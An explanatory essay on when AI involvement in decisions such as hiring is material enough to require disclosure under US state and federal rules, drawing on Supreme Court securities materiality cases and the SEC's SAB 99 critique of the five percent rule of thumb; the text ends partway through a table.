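# When AI involvement in a decision is material enough to require disclosure

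## Why a disclosure rule needs a threshold

AI disclosure laws require organisations to tell people when they have used AI to help make a decision. Illinois has had one for employers since 1 January 2026. Rules in Colorado and California take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover hiring, housing, lending, education and health care (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Anyone writing such a law must decide how much AI use triggers the duty, because hardly any office now makes decisions without some AI.

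Lawyers call this kind of threshold materiality. A fact is *material* when it is important enough that the law requires someone to disclose it or forbids them to misstate it. The term is best known from US securities law, where companies must tell investors what a hypothetical "reasonable investor" would find important. Colorado's legislators have since used it in AI law, writing a duty that applies when an organisation uses software to "materially influence" certain decisions about a person.

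### Two rules that would not work

If a law required people to disclose every use of AI, a recruiter who typed a rejection letter would probably owe the applicant a notice, because the spellchecker may run on a machine-learning model. Officials have repeatedly had to exclude such uses from their rules. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists spell-checking, calculators and spam filters among its excluded technologies. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which contains purchasing rules from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets policy for US federal agencies, takes a different approach. It probably exempts an ordinary word processor that happens to contain AI for correcting grammar, but probably not one that people use mainly for its AI.

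OMB faced the same problem when it asked agencies to publicly list their uses of AI. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) called it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf AI products individually, and let agencies certify once a year that such uses exist. The list still had 3,611 entries for 2025, more than double the previous year's 1,757, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

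The opposite rule, disclosing only decisions that software makes with no human involved, has a different flaw. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for 10 posts. An AI tool scores and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter sees the ranked list but opens only the top 100 files. The tool ranks applicant A 640th, so nobody opens A's file. It ranks applicant B 60th, and the recruiter interviews B but then rejects them. A language model summarises B's interview notes for the recruiter and drafts both applicants' rejection letters.

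The employer can argue that software decided nothing alone, since a recruiter had the whole list, chose where to stop opening files and picked the ten people to hire. Yet A's application went unread because of a number that an AI tool produced.

### Involvement and influence

In this hiring round, AI produced the scores, the summary of B's interview, and the text of the letters. All three count as *AI involvement*, meaning any use of an AI system in reaching or communicating a decision. *AI influence* is narrower and means the difference an AI output made to the decision, compared with what the employer would have decided without it.

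The letters are the clearest case of AI use that did not affect the decision. The recruiter had decided on both A and B before the model wrote the letters, so without it both would have received the same answer, written by a person. A letter that invents a reason for the rejection could mislead B about whether to complain, which would be a real harm, but it would not change the decision. Colorado's legislators listed "communication of decisions" among the routine processes their law does not cover.

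Of the 1,000 applicants, 990 will be rejected whatever the tool does, so A's rejection alone is no evidence that the score harmed A. The score may have changed A's chance of having a human read the file, but the size of that change depends on what the recruiter would have done without the tool. If the recruiter would have read 100 files at random, the tool reduced A's chance of being read from one in ten to zero. If the recruiter would have read all 1,000, A would certainly have been read. The tool helped B if the alternative was 100 random files, because it raised B's chance of being read from one in ten to a certainty, even though B didn't get the job.

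The summary could have had no effect on the decision, or it could have determined it. A recruiter who remembers the interview well may hardly glance at the summary. But if the recruiter no longer remembers the interviews distinctly and the model left out B's best answer, the summary may be why B lost. Knowing only that a model wrote the summary isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

A's case is also odd in that nobody ever rejected A. US federal policy recognises such cases. In April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought issued memorandum M-25-21, which contains the government's current rules on its own use of AI, under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. He wrote that risks can arise even when it isn't apparent that a decision took place, for instance when an AI application "silently declines to take an action", and whether or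 not the people involved know how far the AI influenced the result.

### Influence, stakes and audience

How much the AI influenced a decision, how much the decision matters to the person, and who should be told about it are separate questions. People easily confuse them, partly because the word "material" is used for all three. Colorado's statute, for example, uses "materially" to describe both how software influences a decision and how a decision reduces someone's access to a job or a loan.

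The influence AI has on a decision doesn't always match the decision's stakes. An algorithm that picks the next song on a playlist has total influence over something that hardly matters, while a doctor who glances at an AI summary before deciding on surgery may take almost nothing from it, even though the decision matters enormously. Colorado's legislators and OMB both set separate tests for influence and stakes, and a use of AI has to meet both. They could have multiplied the two instead, so that even a slight AI role would trigger disclosure when the stakes were very high. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), Scott Kupor, who directs the federal government's human-resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), tells agencies to ask first whether the AI output is a principal basis for the decision, and then whether the decision has a significant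 effect on something like access to employment.

In the hiring example, the stakes are the same for every applicant, but different audiences need different information. A and B would like to know why they were rejected. Colorado's statute requires the organisation to give them a general notice beforehand, which may be a public posting. If the software materially influenced an adverse decision, the organisation must also explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days of the decision. A regulator has less use for either applicant's story than for the pattern across all 1,000, such as whether the tool moves older applicants down the list. In the federal case, the public gets an inventory.

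Securities disclosure follows a different standard, *financial materiality*, under which a risk counts if it matters to the company's shareholders. A's unread file costs the employer nothing unless A sues or the press reports it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 recorded AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies behind them and found that disclosure covered two-thirds of system failures but only 2% of what it classes as social system harms.

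How low a threshold can sensibly go also depends on the audience. An analyst can sort an inventory of 3,611 rows by agency and purpose, but a job-seeker who gets a notice from every employer has no similar way to sort the notices. A use of AI might therefore reasonably belong in a public register without being worth a separate message to each applicant.

### A ladder of wordings

Legislators have argued mostly about influence, and they have come up with quite a few phrases for it. The table lists them from narrowest to broadest, by the ordinary meaning of their words.

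| Wording | Where it appears | Roughly what triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "solely" | European Union data protection law | Software decides and no human takes a real part |
| "principal basis" | US federal memorandum M-25-21 | The AI output is a main ground for the decision |
| "substantially replace" | California's regulations | The output stands in for human judgment |
| "substantial factor" | Colorado's 2024 law, since repealed | The output carries real weight among other factors |
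| "more than de minimis" | Colorado's 2026 law | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| any use | Illinois's law and draft rules | The employer uses AI for an employment decision |

*De minimis* is lawyers' Latin for something too small for the law to take notice of.

The order is less firm than a table makes it look, because the definition behind each phrase can move it up or down. As written, California's "substantially replace" may well be narrower than the federal "principal basis", although it sounds broader. California's regulators defined it to mean a decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to decide otherwise. An employer with one such reviewer is outside the rule, whereas the federal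 test can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the new wording may have lowered the threshold, since the old law's "substantial factor" likely set a higher one. Zweifel-Keegan nonetheless calls the new law as a whole narrower than the old. Both can be right, because a law's reach depends on more than how it describes AI's influence on a decision.

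Illinois comes closest to the lowest threshold. Its Department of Human Rights announced draft notice rules on 15 May 2026, described in the department's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)* (2026). An employer would have to give notice whenever AI outputs "influence or facilitate" an employment decision, according to Hinshaw's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*. The notice would cover how the employer uses the technology and what kinds of data go into the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). "Facilitate" is broad enough that it clearly covers the summary of B's interview, even if the recruiter ignored it. It would cover the letters only if announcing a decision helps to make it, and most people would say it doesn't.

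### What "principal basis" requires

Officials have applied the federal wording in detail to hiring. Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's rights or access to work. The wording is "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. The memorandum was still in force when Kupor wrote in August 2026, and Kupor told agencies to follow it wherever the two documents disagreed.

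High-impact status mainly requires an agency to test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a human review where appropriate. It also affects disclosure, because the reporting guidance requires an agency to list each high-impact use individually in the inventory, even when the product came off the shelf. Pre-employment screening is on Vought's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, but must then publish a summary of its reasons.

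Kupor's guidance describes the inquiry into whether that rebuttal works as "functional, not formal". The agency should look for what actually justifies the decision. The AI output generally isn't a principal basis if an official reviews the applicant's whole file and gives reasons based on that file, but it is one if officials merely ratify what the system produced, even if they sign the form. For scores and rankings, Kupor added that an official must be able to trace each score to the agency's adopted scoring plan and to the applicant's answers.

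If the employer in the example were a federal agency, A's case would clearly require disclosure, because nobody opened the file and the rank is the only justification for the decision. In B's case, the summary would meet the disclosure threshold if the agency's written reasons only restated it, but not if they were drawn from the interview notes.

Critics think this exempts too much. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected, in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not require the label. The objection is a good one, because a score can influence a decision without appearing in its justification. A recruiter who sees a low score beside a name may read the file looking for weaknesses, find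 some, and write them down in good faith. The written reasons are then all the recruiter's own, even though the score influenced how the recruiter read the file. Kupor tried to close this gap by asking that the official would reach the same result from the source documents alone, but an official who has already seen the score is badly placed to know whether that is true.

In Kupor's defence, an auditor can check whether written reasons cite the file, but can't check what the recruiter was thinking. A test of justification gives up some accuracy to be enforceable. Even so, it hasn't produced agreement. OPM complained in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that others had been "overly cautious" in reading the high-impact standard, and FedScoop found that agencies varied substantially in which uses they disclosed as high-impact.

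### What each mistake costs

If the threshold is too low, the notices stop carrying information. Under an any-use rule, the employer sends all 1,000 applicants the same message, and a second employer, which used AI only to draft its letters, might feel obliged to send a similar one. A receives both and can't tell which employer left the application unread. Someone applying for fifty jobs would have good reason to stop reading them.

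Colorado's legislators delayed the detailed notice until after an adverse decision. This should reduce the number of notices in fields where most people get what they apply for, but it makes much less difference in hiring. If the ranking materially influenced every rejection in the example, the employer would still owe 990 detailed notices out of 1,000.

If the threshold is too high, the AI's influence stays hidden. Under a rule that covered only fully automated decisions, the employer could argue that it didn't have to tell A about the tool, and A would continue to assume that a person had read the application and preferred someone else. A high threshold also lets employers avoid disclosure by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the tool suggests. The employer initially judges whether its own use of AI has crossed the threshold, and A can't challenge that judgment because, without a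 notice, A doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

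## The reasonable investor test in the US Supreme Court

Corporate managers, like the employer in the hiring example, are the first to judge whether a fact is important enough to disclose. US courts have spent fifty years working out how to review those judgments. The Supreme Court set the standard in 1976 and has since twice rejected a simpler rule that would have given managers an exact threshold for disclosure.

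### "Would", not "might"

The standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about a takeover. In February 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC's voting shares from TSC's founder and his family. National then put five of its nominees on TSC's ten-member board. Eight months later the board, with National's nominees abstaining, agreed to sell all of TSC's assets to National. TSC's shareholders would get preferred shares in National and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price.

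The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a proxy statement, the document in which a company asks for their votes, and recommended the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued, arguing that the companies had left out material facts about how far National controlled TSC and how good the terms were. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, forbids companies to mislead shareholders about a "material fact" in a proxy statement, and the justices had to decide what "material" meant.

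An appeals court had ruled for Northway on the basis that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for a unanimous Court, changed "might" to "would". Under his test, there must be a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would find the fact important when voting. He also restated the test as a substantial likelihood that the fact would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available to the shareholder.

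The Court made the change because "might" covers nearly everything. Marshall agreed with an earlier judge, Henry Friendly, that the word was "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely". Managers can owe a great deal of money if a court finds that they left out a material fact. If anything that might matter is material, their safest course is to disclose everything, and Marshall feared they would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Job applicants who receive an AI notice from every employer would have a similar problem, but the law would require those notices, whereas Marshall was worried that managers would disclose too much out of fear.

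A plaintiff doesn't have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would have "assumed actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations. Marshall wrote that a court would ideally find out whether the shareholders would still have approved the deal if they had known the truth, but he didn't require this because nobody can establish it with certainty. He thought courts should resolve doubts about how critical a fact was in favour of shareholders, partly because managers control what goes into the document.

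Measuring AI's influence on a decision means comparing it with the decision that would have been made without AI. The Supreme Court faced a similar hypothetical comparison and chose the reasonable investor test, which doesn't depend on it. That makes the test relevant to AI disclosure.

### How the total mix works

The appeals court had thought it important that the proxy statement didn't mention that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board. Marshall was less sure, because the statement prominently disclosed National's 34% stake, its five nominees to TSC's board and the jobs they held at National. A shareholder who had read that already knew that National had some influence over TSC. Disclosing the chairmanship might have added something, but not so obviously that a court could call the omission material without a trial.

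The result would have been different if the companies had left out the stake and the nominees. In a footnote, Marshall wrote that the omission would have been misleading whether or not National controlled TSC, since it clearly had "some influence" and shareholders would obviously want to know about it. An employer who called the ranking tool unimportant on the grounds that the recruiter had the final say would therefore not persuade a securities lawyer, because influence can be important to know about even when it falls well short of control.

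The parties also disagreed about the size of the premium. The proxy statement reported an investment bank's view that the deal was fair, and mentioned that shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price of their shares. At the market prices printed in the statement, the holder of a TSC common share worth $13.25 would get securities worth $16.19, a premium of 22%. But the bank had valued the warrants at $3.50 each instead of their market price of $5.25, because the deal would put a large number of new warrants on the market. Using the bank's valuation, the premium was only 2%. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen in anticipation of the deal, and that measured from early October, when they set the terms, the premium was 14%.

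Marshall found that a court couldn't say, as a matter of law, that 14% was insubstantial. He left for trial whether shareholders had been led to expect 22%, and whether the gap between 22% and 14% was material. Although every figure in the dispute was known to the cent, judging materiality still required what Marshall called "delicate assessments" of the inferences a reasonable shareholder would draw.

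### Events that may never happen

National's stake in TSC already existed when shareholders received the proxy statement. Often, though, investors most want to know about something that might happen. The Supreme Court addressed such events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988).

Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. In September 1976 its managers began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering. During 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger negotiations. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer from Combustion of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud, claiming that the denials had kept the price artificially low. The justices adopted Marshall's definition of materiality for Rule 10b-5, so the test now applies to investors deciding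 whether to trade as well as shareholders deciding how to vote.

Basic wanted a bright-line rule that merger talks become material only once the two sides have agreed in principle on the price and structure of the deal. One argument for the rule was that early talks often collapse, so news of them would give investors false hope. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing on this point for all six justices who took part, answered by quoting an appeals court, which had said that this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits" who can't understand that a merger is risky until it closes. Another argument was that secrecy helps companies negotiate. Blackmun thought this might justify letting a company stay quiet for a while, but that it had nothing to do with whether an investor would find the talks important.

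The remaining argument was that managers need a rule they can follow. Blackmun accepted that a bright-line rule is easier to apply, but wrote that any rule that makes a single fact always decisive "must necessarily be overinclusive or underinclusive".

He instead adopted a test from a 1968 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*. A court weighs the probability of an event against its magnitude for the company. To judge the probability of a merger, it looks for signs of interest at the top of both companies, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. To judge the magnitude, it looks at factors such as the size of the companies and the likely premium over the market price.

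Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and investors don't know about a possible bid. If there is a 10% chance of a bid at $80, and the shares will otherwise stay at $50, the expected value of a share is 0.1 × $80 + 0.9 × $50 = $53. The table shows how the expected value changes with the chance or the price.

| Chance of a bid | Bid price | Expected value of a $50 share | Difference from market price |
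|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $52 | $50.20 | 0.4% |
| 10% | $80 | $53 | 6% |
| 50% | $80 | $65 | 30% |
| 90% | $80 | $77 | 54% |

Someone about to sell at $50 would probably want to know about a one-in-ten chance of $80, but not about a one-in-ten chance of $52. The table also shows the problem with the bright line. If companies typically agree in principle when a deal is about 90% likely, then talks with a 50% chance of success would count as immaterial, even though anyone who sold then would give up $15 a share in expected value. Blackmun cited a case in which a court found negotiations material although the merger was still less than probable. In another, a court found an offer to negotiate immaterial when the target never acknowledged it and the offer was dead within two days.

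The arithmetic is only an illustration, because Blackmun didn't tell courts to multiply. He quoted an advisory committee's view that "it is not possible to translate this into a numerical formula". Nobody knows the true probability of a merger, and a court that did would still have to decide whether 6% is enough. The test stops a court from dismissing an event just because it is unlikely, or treating it as important just because it would be large.

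Blackmun also rejected the appeals court's view in the same case that talks become material whenever a company denies them, because a trivial fact stays trivial even if someone lies about it. By that reasoning, an employer that falsely claimed a person had written A's rejection letter would have lied, but perhaps not about something material.

### Statistical significance as a cut-off

Lawyers again argued for a bright-line rule in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), this time one borrowed from science. Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam, which made up 70% of its sales according to the National Law Review. Some users reported losing their sense of smell. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011), investors sued because the company had given the market only favourable information about Zicam. Matrixx had also warned of possible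 lawsuits over the product without mentioning that some people had already sued.

Law360's *Materiality And Statistical Significance Explained* (2010) put the number of reports between 12 and 23, against millions of units sold. Matrixx argued that this was too few to be statistically significant and that the reports therefore couldn't be material. A result is statistically significant when data that striking would rarely occur by chance if the drug had no effect. The trial court agreed with Matrixx and dismissed the case, but an appeals court reinstated it, and the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the investors.

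According to FaegreBD's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that doctors, regulators and courts often act on evidence of causation that isn't statistically significant, so reasonable investors would sometimes do so too. But the mere existence of reports that people fell ill after taking a medicine isn't enough, because some people will fall ill after taking any popular medicine. Materiality depends on "the source, content, and context of the reports". In this case, the New York Times reported, the investors alleged that three medical professionals and researchers had told the company about more than ten patients.

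Weighing probability and magnitude helps to explain why this is right. If investors had thought there was a one-in-ten chance that Matrixx would have to withdraw Zicam, the expected loss would have been 7% of the company's sales. A scientist studying whether Zicam destroys the sense of smell can wait for better data, but an investor has to decide in the meantime whether to hold the shares, and a 10% chance may be enough to affect that decision.

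The law firm WilmerHale warned in *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* that companies that speak publicly about product safety must now seriously consider disclosing even anecdotal evidence. The justices decided only that the investors' allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, so the opinion doesn't specify how many reports, from how many doctors, would be material.

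Someone writing a threshold for AI might adopt the same cut-off and require disclosure only when there is statistically significant evidence that a tool changes decisions. An employer with few applicants might then never have to disclose, because it would never have enough data.

### A material fact that a company may keep to itself

Companies don't have to disclose every material fact. Blackmun noted in *Basic* that silence isn't misleading unless there is a duty to speak, and Sotomayor wrote in *Matrixx*, as quoted in the National Law Review, that companies can control what they must disclose "by controlling what they say to the market". The Court went further in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024).

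Macquarie owned terminals that stored, among other things, a heavy fuel oil containing around 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5.

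Item 303, a separate SEC regulation, requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. An appeals court found that Moab had plausibly alleged that Macquarie broke this regulation, and let the suit proceed for that reason. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Sotomayor wrote for the Court that even when a company has a duty to disclose something, investors can't sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

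A pure omission is a failure to say anything about a subject, while a half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake. If he doesn't tell his parents, that is a pure omission, but if he tells them only that he had dessert, that is a half-truth. Her other example of a half-truth was a person selling land who reveals that there may be two new roads nearby but doesn't mention a third that could cut the property in half.

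Companies that stay silent can still face legal action. The SEC can enforce Item 303, and a different statute lets investors sue when a company leaves a required fact out of a registration statement, a disclosure document for securities it is offering. Sotomayor also left open exactly when a statement becomes a half-truth, and much of the argument in later cases is likely to be about that question.

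In the hiring example, this difference could depend on one sentence in A's rejection letter. Suppose the employer writes only that it won't be taking the application further, without explaining how it decided. Now suppose it adds that "our recruiters read applications carefully before choosing whom to interview". That is true of the 100 files the recruiter opened, but A will take it to mean that somebody read A's. Securities law doesn't protect job applicants, but if a law like Rule 10b-5 did, it would apply only to the second letter, and the employer could comply by deleting the sentence. Legislators would have to write a separate duty to disclose to make the employer tell A about the ranking, and the definition of materiality would then determine only how far that duty extends.

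### Who is the reasonable investor?

The economic consultancy NERA called the definition of materiality "somewhat elusive". One reason is that real shareholders range from professional analysts to people who have never opened a company filing. Justice Blackmun's reasonable investor understands that mergers can fall through and can discount for that risk. This describes an analyst reasonably well but may overestimate many other shareholders.

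One response is to make the hypothetical reasonable investor more like the actual investors in a particular market. *Who is the "reasonable investor"?*, an article by capital-markets practitioners, examines *Flannery v. SEC* and *United States v. Litvak* and finds signs that courts may give more weight to how sophisticated those investors are and what kinds of information they usually consider. This would make the test more realistic, but the same fact could then be material in one market and immaterial in another, so a company could learn less from other companies' cases.

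A related complaint is that judges apply the test by intuition. Under Marshall's opinion, judges should decide materiality only when reasonable minds couldn't differ, and leave the rest to a trial. In practice they often have to rule early, because Congress has barred plaintiffs in securities fraud cases from getting a company's internal documents until the judge has decided whether to dismiss the suit. Judges usually have little evidence at that stage of what investors think. When they treat a company's optimistic statements about itself as sales talk that no investor would rely on, they are partly guessing, since there is little research on whether investors do rely on it. NERA suggested that analysing what people write about a company could make the assessment less subjective.

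### Share prices as a measure

Share prices seem to offer a way to judge whether information is important without guessing what a reasonable investor would think. If a price jumps when news comes out, investors evidently thought the news was important. The majority in *Basic* gave this idea some support in a separate part of the opinion, where they let courts presume that people who trade in a well-developed market rely on the market price, and that the price reflects most public information.

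Two of the six justices disagreed with that part. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought judges weren't equipped to say which economic theories describe the market correctly. The majority itself admitted it was puzzling that three denials had kept the market misinformed about Basic for 14 months if traders were so eager for information.

Open Casebook's *Securities Trading* points out that the theory can't be completely true in its strongest form, in which the price always equals the best estimate of what a share is worth. If it were, nobody could profit from researching a company, so nobody would do the research that keeps the price accurate.

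Even in a fairly efficient market, price movements are a limited test of materiality. A price can't respond to a fact that nobody has revealed, so the effect can be measured only after the fact comes out, and by then other news has usually come out too. Macquarie's 41% fall followed an announcement about lost storage contracts, which makes it hard to infer what investors in 2016 would have thought of the sulfur rule. More basically, managers must decide what to disclose before they can see how the price responds. A price movement is good evidence in a lawsuit about the past, but it can't replace a definition that people can apply in advance.

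### What defenders reply

Defenders of the test mostly accept that it is vague but say the trouble is how people apply it. *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (Ho, 2024) reports that several of them spoke at a meeting of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee on 7 March 2024. John White, a former director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, said the Supreme Court's definitions had "stood the test of time". He stressed that the standard is "would" and not "could", for the same reason Marshall gave in 1976. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant and the architect of the agency's 1999 guidance on materiality in financial statements, attributed most problems to oversight, governance, accountability and enforcement.

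Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, described how people misuse the concept of materiality. When staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened fake accounts, he suggested, managers could tell themselves that a few thousand accounts were insignificant next to the bank's many millions and didn't need to be reported to the board. He also imagined an employee who steals $50,000 from a company with $500 billion in assets. The sum is trivial, but if the company's controls let someone steal $50,000, "what couldn't they steal?" An error can matter because of what it reveals about the system that produced it. A single absurdly low score from a tool that ranks applicants could matter for the same reason.

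The best evidence at the meeting came from Preeti Choudhary, an accounting professor at the University of Arizona, who had studied 2,500 audits of public companies from 2004 to 2015. There were no errors in 18% of them. In 41%, the company waived every error, leaving them all uncorrected. It corrected all the errors in 10% and some in 30%. So about half of the companies with errors corrected none. Under 1% waived errors above the materiality threshold, and 12% of those cases led to restated accounts.

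Most of this may be innocent, because a company doesn't have to correct an immaterial error. Choudhary said that managers who waived the large errors might have misunderstood the guidance or used its contextual factors as an excuse, and that the study couldn't tell which. This weakens Turner's defence somewhat, because if the right answer always depends on context, it is hard to show that anyone has applied the test wrongly, and that is partly a fault of the test. Still, the bright-line rules that lawyers have proposed to the Supreme Court would have excused Basic's denials and Matrixx's silence about Zicam, so it isn't obvious that such a rule would serve investors better.

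### What the test presupposes

Courts can apply such a vague test partly because investors want roughly the same thing. Investors differ in wealth and expertise, but a judge can safely assume that they want to make money, and can infer from that what they would find important. A judge can't make an equally safe assumption about people affected by an AI tool. One applicant might mainly want a person to read the application, another might want to know what went wrong in the interview, and a third might object to software scoring people at all.

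The test also assumes that the reader has a decision to make. TSC's shareholders were about to vote, and the people who sold Basic's shares were choosing whether to sell. A fact is material if it would matter to that choice. In A's case, the employer made the decision. A can still decide whether to complain or apply elsewhere, but information that helps with those choices may have little to do with how much the tool influenced the employer.

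In securities law, "material" describes how important a piece of information is to the person who reads it. Colorado's legislators used "materially influence" to describe how much a piece of software affected someone else's decision. The use of software can matter to a person without affecting the decision. For example, a job applicant might care a great deal that a model summarised the interview, even if the recruiter never looked at the summary.

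Finally, a court in a securities case can check its view of whether a fact was material against what happened to the share price, though that measure has faults. A's chance of having someone read the file has no market price. The nearest substitute would be to compare the employer's decisions with and without the tool, but the employer normally holds all the data needed to do so.

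## The five percent rule of thumb and the SEC's answer to it

The Supreme Court refused to give managers an exact threshold, but accountants had been using one for years. Many treated an error in a company's accounts as immaterial if it came to less than five percent, usually of the company's income. In 1999 the SEC's staff told companies that they could use that figure as a first step but couldn't rely on it alone.

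A company whose earlier accounts contain a material error must formally restate them and file a public notice warning investors not to rely on the old ones. If managers judge the error immaterial and the auditor agrees, the company can leave it alone or correct it much less conspicuously, as Acito, Burks and Johnson (2019) explain in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*. Audit Analytics (2020) found that 79.7% of restatements in 2019 came without a prior warning, the highest share since 2005.

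The five percent rule is a rule of thumb that nobody enacted. In 1980 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting standards, considered setting a general percentage for materiality. One study it looked at suggested that a rule of thumb of five to ten percent of net income was in wide use, while another showed little uniformity among auditors. Regulators had also issued figures between one and ten percent for particular disclosures. FASB declined to set a general figure because it thought only people with all the facts could judge materiality.

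The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), usually called SAB 99, recounts this history and describes the version of the rule companies had come to use. Under it, an error below five percent didn't matter unless the circumstances were particularly egregious, such as senior managers taking the company's money.

### A percentage of what?

Five percent usually means five percent of pre-tax or net income. According to a review of audit manuals that Acito and colleagues cite, six of the eight largest audit firms expect, suggest or require their staff to use five percent of pre-tax income. The manuals cap the errors an auditor finds at 50% to 90% of the threshold, to leave room for errors the auditor misses.

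Accountants also compare errors with revenue, total assets or equity, which is what the owners would have left if the company paid all its debts. The choice of benchmark can determine whether an error exceeds five percent. Suppose a company that pays tax at 25% counts $6 million of inventory it doesn't have. This overstates its income by $6 million before tax and $4.5 million after tax. The table uses the after-tax figure for net income and equity.

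| Base | Amount in the accounts | Five percent of it | The error as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax income | $100 million | $5 million | 6% |
| Net income | $75 million | $3.75 million | 6% |
| Equity | $600 million | $30 million | 0.75% |
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $50 million | 0.6% |
| Total assets | $1,500 million | $75 million | 0.4% |

The error is over the threshold when measured against either income figure, but far below it when measured against any of the other bases. An accountant can compensate by using a smaller percentage for a larger base. Half a percent of this company's revenue is $5 million, the same as five percent of its pre-tax income. Acito and colleagues found managers citing cut-offs of 0.5% to 3% for assets, liabilities, equity or revenue, but also managers applying the full five percent to those bases. For the median company in their sample, five percent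 of earnings was $3 million and five percent of assets was $84 million.

The percentage also depends on the period. If the whole $6 million error fell in a quarter with $25 million of pre-tax income, it would be 24% of that income. If the company earned only $10 million in a bad year, the same inventory error would be 60% of income. Auditors often adjust income to keep unusual results from distorting the percentage. In research on British audits that Acito and colleagues cite, about half of auditors added back one-off or non-cash items before calculating it.

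A percentage threshold for AI would run into the same problem. If the ranking tool in the hiring example changed two of the ten hires, it changed 20% of the hires but only 0.4% of the applicants' results, because two of the 1,000 applicants lost a job and two gained one.

### Errors made to fit

By the late 1990s, the SEC's more serious complaint about the rule was that some managers were using it to decide how large an error to make. In a 1998 speech quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, said some companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then argue that the effect is too small to matter.

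A strict five percent rule would appeal to managers who want to hide a fall in earnings. Suppose a company's true net income falls from $75 million to $73 million. If its managers overstate the second figure by 4.9%, they can report $76.6 million, and investors will see growth of 2% instead of a decline of nearly 3%. Nobody could object under the rule, because an error of less than 5% would be immaterial by definition.

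Levitt asked the SEC's staff for guidance, and they published SAB 99 in August 1999. It begins with a company whose errors overstated net income by 4%. The managers and the auditor had concluded that the accounts were acceptable because no item was wrong by more than 5%. The staff wrote that the managers and auditor could not assume this, and that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

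The SEC staff had no objection to a company using five percent to form a preliminary assumption that an error is unlikely to be material, as long as it then considered all other relevant factors. SAB 99 isn't a binding regulation, and Lynn Turner, the chief accountant at the time, said in the SEC's *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing the Concept of Materiality* (1999) that it didn't "break any new ground". Turner was probably right about the law, since the bulletin applies the Supreme Court's test to accounts, but a company that had relied on five percent alone would still have had to change its practice.

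The staff also said that intent doesn't make an error material but can be strong evidence that it is, because managers who shift earnings on purpose presumably think investors will care about the result. A deliberate error can be unlawful even if it is immaterial, because a separate statute requires companies to keep books that are accurate in "reasonable detail", regardless of what investors find important. Insignificant mistakes from the normal running of an accounting system generally don't violate that statute.

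### Nine reasons a small error can matter

SAB 99 lists nine considerations that may make a small error material.

| The error... | Why an investor might care |
|---|---|
| concerns something the company can measure precisely | A company should know what it owes its suppliers, but can only estimate what a lawsuit will cost |
| masks a change in earnings or another trend | A decline may look like growth |
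| hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts | The company did worse than the market expected |
| turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | An error of $1 million can turn a loss of $500,000 into a profit of $500,000 |
| concerns an important part of the business | It may be small for the company but large for the division investors are watching |
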